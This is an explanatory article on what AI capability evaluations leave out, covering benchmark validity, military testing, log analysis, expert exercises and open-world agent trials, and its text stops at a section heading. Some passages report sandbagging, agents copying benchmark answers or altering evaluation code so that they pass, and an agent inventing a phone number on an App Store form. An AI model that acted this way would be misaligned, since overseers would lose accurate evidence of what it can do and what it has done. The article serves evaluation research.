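# Hard-to-measure factors left out of AI capability evaluations, and how evaluation suites are extended to include them

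## What capability evaluations measure and what they leave out

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do or what its operator allows. Developers, governments and customers use these evaluations to compare systems, decide on releases and judge how dangerous a system might be. Most take the form of an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. A suite that many groups share is usually called a benchmark.

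An evaluation needs a task, a system under test, a grader and a score. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is one of the simplest. The task is to answer a word problem in a few words or figures. The system under test is a language model and whatever surrounds it, such as its instructions, its tools and the limit on how much text it may produce. An automatic grader, which is a program that marks outputs without human judgement, checks only whether each answer matches a stored one. The score is the share of answers that match.

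Evaluators count matches with stored answers in order to measure a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to separate the task and the metric from the phenomenon they stand for, in this case "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Inferring that a model reasons well about mathematics because it matched 90% of the stored answers requires evidence beyond the score.

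Claims about work in the world need a longer run of inferences. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a typical one. A model scores well on a broad battery of tests, and people read the score as general reasoning ability. They then expect a product built on the model to perform a professional task, they expect human reviewers to improve the result, and on that basis somebody authorises its use. The benchmark answers, the product's output, the work after review and the eventual consequences are four different objects of study, and the score records only the benchmark answers. Reynolds puts the difficulty in a formula:

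$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

When one inference builds on another, having good enough evidence for the intended use of each does not guarantee good enough evidence for the two combined, because the studies behind them may concern different systems, people, conditions or outcomes. For example, a benchmark of legal questions and a law firm's trial of lawyer-reviewed memos can both be sound but unrelated. Reynolds also gives a real case in which vendors of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because of how they had built them. Magesh and colleagues then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

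### The terms

Driving offers an everyday example for each of the terms that follow.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. A multiple-choice test on road signs has high construct validity as a measure of how well someone knows the signs, but very low validity as a measure of how well they drive.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. A learner driver who passes a driving test on dry, quiet streets may not cope with an icy motorway at night, even though the test did measure driving. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides external validity by the people, tasks and settings to which a finding extends. Whether a problem is one of external validity depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for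 credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on the amount of text an agent may use. If the benchmark explicitly measures one configuration of model, software and budget, the cap is part of that configuration and limits only where the result applies.

An *omitted factor* is something that affects real-world success but that the test neither contains nor scores. For example, a driving test omits navigation if the examiner calls out every turn.

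An *operational factor* is a non-technical requirement of an undertaking, such as supply, staffing, timing, access or avoiding detection. Even if its drivers are skilled, a parcel firm needs them to turn up, and it needs fuel and somewhere to unload. Capability evaluations often omit operational factors, but they omit technical ones too.

*Uplift* is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. For example, a courier's uplift from satellite navigation is the time she saves compared with using her paper map. Comparing it with using no map would overstate the uplift.

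### Three claims from one score

People use the same score to support the claim that a system can do a task at its best, that it does the task reliably, or that using it changes outcomes. Suppose an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps with tools) succeeds on half of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or about 99.9%. The chance of ten successes in a row is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. A score of 50% is therefore strong evidence that the agent can do the task but can't be relied on to do it. The score doesn't show whether using the agent changes outcomes, because it includes no measurement of how people do without the agent.

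When an evaluation is used to support a claim about a system's best performance, the main concern is that something in the test held the system back, such as poor instructions, a small budget or a missing tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, defines capabilities as what a system can do and how competently "in specific conditions". It adds that performance depends heavily on the chosen examples and prompts, which makes it hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. Whether the average user would get the same result matters much less here, because one skilled person succeeding once with a dangerous capability may be enough to cause harm.

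Reliability covers how much a system's performance varies from one attempt to the next. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, report that the most capable systems reached 50% success on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems manage longer tasks, so these durations are out of date, but the fivefold gap still shows how much the result depends on the success rate required. Tidy tests also leave out small disturbances that break long tasks, such as a website pop-up that derails an agent's whole run. In the opinion article *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar attribute business users' disappointment to unreliable performance rather than poor performance. Their organisations run evaluations, so they may have an interest in this claim, but the distinction is fair.

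Supporting a claim about outcomes requires testing the model with the people who use it and comparing the results with what they would have done otherwise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. They cite another in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a human and the model did together. A test of the model alone would show neither result. *Reality Check* (2025) describes the inability to account for how people interpret and use outputs as arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking. A missing reviewer, a confused user or a weak comparison group can therefore invalidate a claim about outcomes without affecting a claim about the model's best performance.

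### Why evaluators leave factors out

What evaluations measure depends largely on how easily answers can be graded. A program can mark ten thousand answers overnight, far more than an expert could. Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, including researchers' suggestions that their design better captured what users want.

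Evaluators also need repeatable conditions. If two systems face different customers, or the same website on different days, a difference in score may come from the customer or the website. Keeping conditions the same makes the comparison fair, but often makes the task unlike the job. *Reality Check* attributes the reliance on static datasets and highly constrained tasks to the need for scale, and finds them a poor match for settings where context can change the outcome.

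Sometimes the data an evaluator needs don't exist. Measuring how often a failure does harm requires records of harm, and Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. In other cases the data exist but AI developers withhold them, treating much of what they know about training data and internal tests as proprietary, partly for legitimate commercial and security reasons. Organisations can also withdraw information they used to publish. By August 2026 the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had pulled its public reports from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. Critics see the decision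 as an attempt to reduce oversight.

The last limit is that some tests can be dangerous to run. Bengio and colleagues note that an evaluator might have to prompt a model to do some parts of weapons development to find out whether it can help with them. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore look for substitutes, such as a schema for biothreat questions that covers operational steps on paper.

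Evaluators can still report their results despite these obstacles. In the reporting format from *Evaluation Cards* (2026), they state which users and settings their test represents poorly, and what they gave up to make it feasible and limit its cost.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have dealt with a version of this problem for decades by testing twice. In the United States, according to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Department of Defense to begin reporting operational test results to Congress. The services had to assign operational testing to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the same office that later withdrew its reports.

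*Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, and *operational testing* checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that an aircraft traditionally has to pass both, in that order, before it is fielded. If it fails developmental testing, it returns to the engineers. If it fails operational testing, it goes back to developmental testing.

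DOT&E's *Mission Focused Evaluation* defines operational effectiveness as a system's overall ability to support a successful mission "when used by representative operators in the intended environment". It tells planners to include typical users and maintainers, realistic threats, secure communications and whole missions in developmental tests whenever they can, but states that an operational test is still needed.

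Forty years of keeping both sets of results has given the military something that AI evaluation mostly lacks, which is a record of how far the two disagree. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) presents a comparison of 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004, each with both kinds of test close together in time and the same measure of reliability. Developmental estimates, the council concludes, are often optimistic. It suggests four likely causes:

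- developmental tests use highly trained operators in place of typical ones;
- they leave out the enemy and its countermeasures;
- the operators often know the sequence of events in advance;
- modelling and simulation stand in for some of the system's functions.

Tests of one vehicle with a gun turret show how much test conditions can affect results. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still, drew power from the base and was operated by the contractor's technicians. Turret problems made up 8% of its failure rate. When analysts reweighted those results to match the vehicle's expected pattern of use, the turret's share rose to 23.9%. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the share was 60.4%. Reweighting the existing data recovered part of the difference, but the rest appeared only when the test conditions changed.

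Operational tests also leave things out. For safety, they simulate the functioning of offensive weapons, and they are too short to reveal metal fatigue or ageing. Budgets are often too tight to run them long enough to estimate reliability precisely.

This testing model also doesn't carry over neatly to AI. The National Academies argue that a clean split between the two phases fails because developers retrain models as conditions change and testing has to continue after a system enters service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out operational testing for AI-enabled systems, including tests of the human and the machine as a team, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until procedures for them mature. That exclusion covers language models, the subject of most capability evaluations. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, has also shrunk.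 Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports auditors' finding that the Secretary of Defense ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though it later regained some of the lost posts. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancellations.

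### The direction of the error

Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding problem in AI the "evaluation gap": performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. In their judgement tests often seem to overstate practical utility. Models may have trained on the test questions, multiple-choice formats allow shortcuts, and in one study an agent produced working code that still needed a lot of human effort before a real project could use it. (Maintainers of software projects have since reviewed AI solutions to SWE-bench, a suite of real programming problems, with the same concern in mind.)

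The same report also describes experiments in which some models performed worse during evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. In another study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Scores can overstate how useful a system is in practice even when sandbagging makes them understate what it can do at best, so no single correction would work for every score.

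Let $s$ be the success rate estimated from a test and $r$ the rate in the setting that the claim is about, so that the error is $e = s - r$. If omitted factors push $e$ up on some tasks and down on others with no pattern, the errors tend to cancel, and a larger suite gives a better estimate. If they push it the same way on most tasks, a larger suite of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. Evaluators leave factors out because they are expensive to grade, hard to repeat, unrecorded, secret or dangerous. Factors with those traits might have similar effects on success, but they might also differ. An enemy makes a mission harder, for example, while a helpful colleague, whom a test omits just as easily, makes a job easier. The reasons for leaving factors out therefore don't establish whether the error is systematic or in which direction it runs.

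## Finding the factors an evaluation leaves out

An evaluator needs to know what a test omits before working out whether the omissions raise or lower the score. The four main ways to find out are to check the test's design against a list of questions, read the logs of what the system did, have specialists work through the task together, and give the system a real job. Each generally costs more than the one before, although a day with a group of specialists can cost more than a small real-world trial.

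### Checking the design

A careful reader can check a test's design using only its documentation and a sample of its tasks. Bean and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmark designers based on their review of 445 benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword, and used a language model and then human reviewers to select the final set. The checklist's eight parts cover the definition of the ability being tested, unrelated skills that affect the score, the choice of tasks, reused data, contamination (test material that a model saw in training), statistics, errors, and the overall case for validity.

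One item is for designers to specify the scope of the ability and acknowledge what they excluded. To apply it, an evaluator can write down the claim people will base on the score, break the ability into parts, and note which tasks require each part and whether the grader scores it. A part that no task requires and the grader doesn't score is an omitted factor.

Omitted factors are difficult to find when nobody has said what the test measures. About a fifth of the articles gave no definition, and 47.8% of the definitions in the others were contested. The source of the tasks can also reveal omissions. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the designers took every task from data that was already available. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses these questions omits arithmetic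 with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues identify as a weakness of language models.

Whether an evaluation leaves out a factor depends on the claim its score is used to support. GSM8K's grade-school word problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school math questions, but want more clarity when people use the score as evidence of logical reasoning.

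A design check is limited by what the reader already knows. Someone who has never published an app may not think of the wait for the app store's approval, and no general checklist mentions it. The check also doesn't show how much a factor matters.

If two readers fill in the same checklist differently, at least one of them has misjudged the test, or its documentation is unclear. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the articles reviewed twice and measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance:

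$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers on which two reviewers agree and $q$ is the number of possible answers. The average was 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to agreement on about 76% of articles, compared with 50% from guessing. Even specialists disagree often enough that a second reader is worth having. A completed checklist with no exclusions is another bad sign, since every practical test leaves something out.

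### Reading the logs

An agent's log records its instructions, tools and settings, each step it took, and its final output and grade. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* draws on a close reading of hundreds of logs from prominent agent benchmarks and leaderboards. It groups the problems found in them and compares these with reports from organisations that test advanced AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the problems threaten external validity, and others threaten internal validity, which the paper defines as whether the score reflects the ability under test.

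Threats to internal validity can make scores too high or too low. Web-browsing agents inflated their scores by copying a benchmark's answers from a public repository. Coding agents did so by looking up later versions of a program that already contained the fix, and some agents altered the evaluation code to report success. Scores were too low when agents lacked tools or refused tasks, or when graders were faulty. Installing missing software packages raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10%. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, overly strict numerical ranges led evaluators to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

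Capping how much text an agent may use threatens external validity. In one set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the agents could use, up to 50 million. A test with a lower cap would understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Pass-or-fail grading also threatens external validity. On hard scientific programming problems, some agents wrote useful checks for their own code but didn't finish the task, so they got no credit for that progress.

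The paper recommends four steps:

1. Decide whether the aim is to check the score, predict performance in use or find dangerous actions. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a database may be enough for a safety finding, but estimating how much a behaviour affects scores requires accurate labels across many logs.
2. Make sure the logs contain what the question requires. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing its full instructions.
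3. Write a rubric for labelling the behaviour. Start with a broad question, narrow it by reading examples, and compare the resulting labels with human ones on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. Compare how common the behaviour is in successful and failed runs, then calculate a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no behaviour})}$$

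A ratio of 0.5 means that runs with the behaviour succeed half as often as runs without it. Showing that the behaviour causes failure would take an experiment. If a suite has many tasks, evaluators can use residuals (the differences between actual scores and those a statistical model predicts) to help decide which logs to read first.

The researchers applied these steps to τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow a written policy. The score measures how consistently it succeeds:

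$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}$$

There are $T$ tasks, and the agent succeeds in $c_i$ of its $n_i$ attempts at task $i$. The formula estimates the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. With $k = 5$, this estimate averaged 20.8% across 13 models.

To find faulty tasks, the researchers looked for ones that almost every agent failed and ones on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They used language models to judge whether the benchmark was at fault, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the agents' average rate of consistent passes to 40.0%. On average, the agents had consistently passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks, and about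 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones, so the faulty tasks were almost impossible to pass consistently, whatever the agent's ability.

The logs also revealed the effect of customers who argue, a factor the test mostly omits. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers argue more often would therefore see a difference between the two models that their overall scores don't reflect.

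The correction may also be biased, because the rubric for the language-model judges covered only failed runs. The judges could therefore find faults that made scores too low, but not faults that let agents pass undeservedly. They also flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty, so about a third of its flags were false alarms. A team at Amazon separately checked the 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 41 of them.

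Logs can't show the effect of something that was absent from the test. The researchers could study argumentative customers only because the designers had included some. Logs can also be too long to read easily. *Transect* (2026) describes one from a long AI research task that contained 13 million tokens, 89% of them from work the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. Someone who read only the main agent's steps would miss most of what happened. A reading of the logs is suspect if people disagree with the automated labels, or if a supposed cause of failure appears more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

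### Exercises with operational and scientific experts

Evaluators have to learn which factors a test leaves out from people who know the real task. Frontier Design, a company that evaluates chemical and biological risks from AI, brings such people together in structured exercises. *Sandpaper Socks* (Shoemaker, 2025), a talk by an adviser at the company, describes how these exercises work. Shoemaker began by asking the audience what they would do with socks made of sandpaper. They suggested filing their nails, sanding the floor and throwing the socks away. In a longer session the week before, participants had come up with races, a prank on a roommate and a cult. Quick brainstorming tends to produce conventional answers, so the company gives its exercises more time and structure.

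Frontier Design invites specialists in counterterrorism and crime as well as scientists. For some red-team exercises, in which participants look for ways to misuse a system, it pairs scientists with science-fiction novelists and people from the film industry. The aim is to get beyond the risks that specialists have been discussing for 30 years. Operational and scientific experts then work in small teams to consider why a group would choose a chemical or biological weapon over something easier to obtain, how it would keep its programme secret, and how it would choose and reach a target. With a partner, Nemesis Insights, the company has included such questions in threat schemas, structured lists of what an attacker would need to do.

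The experts work together because technical and operational factors affect each other. In Shoemaker's example, a terrorist group might choose a less effective chemical if doing so made detection less likely. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of staying secret and an 80% chance of working if it does, while another has a 50% chance of staying secret and a 40% chance of working if it does. Their overall chances of success are 8% and 20%. A scientist who considered only technical effectiveness would test whether AI helps with the first plan, although the group would do better with the second. An operational expert working separately might list secrecy as a factor without realising that it changes which technical questions matter.

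Shoemaker gives only hypothetical examples, because much of the company's work is confidential. The talk doesn't report how many factors the exercises found, how teams with novelists compared with teams without them, or whether any evaluation's result changed. The case for mixed teams is plausible, but the public evidence for it is a description by a company that sells these exercises.

Expert exercises also can't show how often a factor matters in practice, and a vivid scenario may get more attention than a common one. An exercise has probably failed if it produces only familiar risks. Running two teams separately gives a rough estimate of how many factors they missed. Suppose one team lists 20 factors, the other lists 15, and five appear on both lists. Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and here it gives a total of $20 \times 15 /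 5 = 60$ factors, of which the teams have found only 30. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every factor is equally easy to find. Experts with similar training tend to think of the same things, so the true total may well be higher.

### Open-world evaluations

Giving a system a real job can reveal obstacles that nobody thought to list. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes five features of open-world evaluations, though an evaluation doesn't need all five to qualify. The evaluation takes place in a real setting, involves work that would take a person days or weeks, and consists of one or a few tasks. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs closely.

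Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-world evaluations are necessary because benchmarks sometimes overstate and sometimes understate AI capabilities. If a task is precise enough to grade automatically, developers can also train a model on it, so scores can rise without an equal gain in the underlying ability. Leaked test questions and tidy test conditions can raise scores further.

Benchmark scores can also be too low. A CAPTCHA or a usage limit may stop an agent that could otherwise do the task, and nobody can watch hundreds of runs to clear such obstacles. Limited budgets can also lower scores. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single project in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and few evaluators could spend that much on every task in a suite. A large sample helps measure average performance, but finding the best an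 agent can do may require spending much more on a few attempts.

#### The App Store experiment

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The team was mainly interested in the steps that coding tests omit, such as setting up security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and getting through review.

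The agent combined Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer over long periods. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of work and $50 in model use. The team ran two rehearsals that stopped before submission, fixed the problems they found, then started the real run. They told the agent it was in an evaluation and they would judge it on avoidable requests for human help.

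Within about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published its privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25, and the other 97.5% was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. That share depends heavily on the setup, because the team had the agent check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through, the agent began delegating the checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

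People intervened five times. Four interventions involved Apple's security rules, the required human approval before release, and a crash in OpenClaw, which had nothing to do with the agent's ability. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find the Apple login details it had received earlier and asked for help. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on. A short coding test probably wouldn't reveal this kind of problem, because the agent wouldn't have to keep track of information for days.

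Another failure in the logs was that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, from a range reserved for fiction, without asking for help. It had asked for help with credentials earlier in the run. The team suspects that the instructions it gave the agent discouraged asking. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store screenshots had visible formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so even real-world acceptance was a weak test of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, the experiment didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

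The experiment shows that this agent could publish a simple app with little help, but not how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single run is limited evidence and that results can differ more between runs than between agents. Other teams may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, partly because websites change and agents can find more information online over time. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved on its own. Judging the output takes expertise and time, and people reading the logs can miss things.

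To make the results easier to interpret, they recommend that evaluators define the ability under test and rehearse before the main run. During the run, evaluators should monitor the agent and record every human intervention, and afterwards publish the logs and costs. An open-world evaluation has gone wrong if the run stalled because of a fault that a rehearsal would have exposed, or if outsiders can't tell from the published records who did what.

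#### A later CRUX experiment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) extended CRUX to a task with no clear measure of success. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

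The agents did well on the parts that existing tests tend to cover. They searched the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although the team had to fix one bug in OpenClaw. They did much worse at deciding what to do with the results. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small or poorly designed tests, and used less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its developer's own agent software, failed in similar ways when the team repeated the test on one question. Tests in which an agent must improve a fixed metric omit much of this judgement, because the agent can see from the metric whether it is making progress.

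The experiment also shows why it can be worth running a task even after asking experts about it. Twelve collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did so by running hasty tests. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. An evaluator who relied on these forecasts would have added a factor that made little difference in this case.

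The rejections were not fully independent, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, and had co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were poor enough for this not to matter, and they published the reviews so that others can judge. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating its own development, and that this could influence their work. They would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future. The team also spent over a hundred hours analysing the experiment's logs, an effort that would be hard to sustain across a large suite.

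### Choosing a procedure

It makes sense to start with the cheapest suitable procedure, because finding a fault in the design or the grader can make an expensive run unnecessary. The choice also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures a particular ability | Check the design, then read a sample of logs | The design reveals missing parts of the ability, and the logs reveal shortcuts and faulty grading |
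| The system can do a task | Read the logs of failed runs, then try an open-world evaluation | One well-documented success is enough, while a failure may come from the setup |
| The system does a task reliably, or better than another system | Check the design, then read logs from many runs | Open-world evaluations have too few runs to measure reliability or rank systems |
| The system could help someone carry out a dangerous undertaking | Hold an exercise with operational and scientific experts | Evaluators can't safely carry out the whole undertaking |
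| Using the system improves results | Use any of the four to decide what a trial with people should include | None of them compares people who have the system with people who don't |

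## Working out which way an omission biases the result

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. The direction of the error depends partly on which figure an evaluator reports. Leaving out one step of a project can lead an evaluator to understate AI's relative benefit and overstate its absolute benefit.

### Success as a chain of steps

Many undertakings succeed only if every step does. If $A_1, \dots, A_n$ stand for success at each step, the chance of overall success is

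$$P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{n-1})$$

Each term after $P(A_1)$ is the chance of completing a step given that all the earlier ones went well.

As an illustration with invented numbers, imagine that teams have to design a device, build a prototype and get it through a safety inspection, but a trial covers only the design and the prototype. Without AI, 60% of teams finish the design and 60% of those build a working prototype, so 36% complete the measured steps. With AI the rates are 90% and 80%, so 72% complete them. The inspection changes the comparison as follows:

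| What counts as success | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured steps only | 0.36 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Measured steps and inspection, which 25% pass either way | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Measured steps and inspection, which 25% pass without AI and 50% with it | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.27 |

If AI doesn't change the inspection pass rate, the trial's ratio is correct but its difference is four times too large. If AI doubles the pass rate, the trial's ratio is too small and its difference is still too large.

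Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the success rates on the measured steps without and with AI, and $o_0$ and $o_1$ the rates on the omitted step. Then

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{m_1}{m_0} \times \frac{o_1}{o_0}, \qquad \text{difference} = m_1 o_1 - m_0 o_0$$

The trial's ratio is too low if AI helps with the omitted step and too high if AI makes it harder. The trial understates the difference in success rates only if AI helps a lot with that step. In this example, AI would have to raise the pass rate from 25% to more than 62.5%. AI could also leave teams worse off overall. If inspectors distrusted AI-assisted designs and passed only 10% of them, 7.2% of teams with AI would succeed, compared with 9% without it.

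A regulator who wants to know how many more devices will reach the market needs the difference in success rates. With the doubled pass rate, 100 teams would produce 27 more successes, compared with the 36 estimated from the trial. For a single success rate, with no comparison, the direction of the bias is certain because adding a step that everyone must complete can't raise the rate.

### Kremer's O-ring model

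The chain is familiar in economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a firm's expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ governs how much capital adds to output, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. The quality $q_i$ is the average share of the product's value that survives task $i$. A $q$ of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value, so the model also covers partial failures. If quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75% however well the other tasks are done.

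The model also explains why the difference shrank in the inspection example. Because the qualities multiply, the gain from improving one task is proportional to the product of the other tasks' qualities. AI that greatly improves the design therefore helps little when most teams will fail the inspection.

Kremer supports the model with broad economic patterns, such as rich countries specialising in complicated products and secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks. He acknowledges that each pattern could have other causes. The patterns make the model plausible for economies, but an evaluator still has to show that a particular project works like a chain.

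A failure at one point doesn't always ruin the whole output. The economist Garett Jones amended Kremer's O-ring model to include "foolproof" sectors, which Collins contrasts with O-ring ones in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* similarly limits the claim that trouble at one point cuts output substantially to cases where the inputs are complementary, meaning that each needs the others to be useful. Kremer gives the example of a second pilot, who can take over if the first one fails.

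A backup is an alternative route to success, and leaving one out makes a test too pessimistic. If the main route succeeds with probability $p$ and the alternative with probability $a$, and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)(1-a)$$

The teams in the earlier example had a 9% chance of success without AI and a 36% chance with it. If the teams that fail then license a device that has already passed inspection, and licensing works 20% of the time, the chances rise to about 27% and 49%. The ratio drops from 4 to 1.8, and the difference from 27 percentage points to about 22. If licensing worked 60% of the time, the chances would be 64% and 74%. Both are higher than the trial's 36% without AI and 72% with it, so the trial would understate success even though it left out a difficult step.

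Evaluators who treat an undertaking as a chain of tasks can also divide it too finely. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can count as one task with a $q$ of 0.97 or as three tasks with a $q$ of about 0.99 each, which give the same product. But an evaluator who lists ten omitted steps and assigns each a cautious-looking 80% gets an overall chance of 11%, mostly because the list is long.

### Steps that depend on one another

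The chain formula is exact when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Evaluators make an error when they measure the steps on different teams and multiply the averages.

For example, if half of all teams are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate for each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both steps, but the true figure is $0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 41\%$, because mostly the same teams succeed at both. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but his model predicts that skilled workers end up in the same firms, which would produce this pattern across firms.

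Dependence between steps can also lower the share of teams that complete them all. A team that saves time on the prototype by skipping documentation is more likely to fail the inspection. If an evaluator knows only that 72% of teams complete the measured steps and 25% pass the inspection, the share doing both could be anywhere from zero to 25%. Multiplying the two rates gives 18%, but the rates alone don't support that figure over any other in the range. Testing the inspection step on teams that have completed the earlier ones would let the evaluator calculate the actual share.

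AI agents can become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones in their working record, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. When the researchers showed the model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. Asking it to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing only recent turns suits only tasks in which old information stops mattering, and a shorter record might also help for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate performance over a long run from the error rate on fresh, isolated steps.

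### Ord's half-life model

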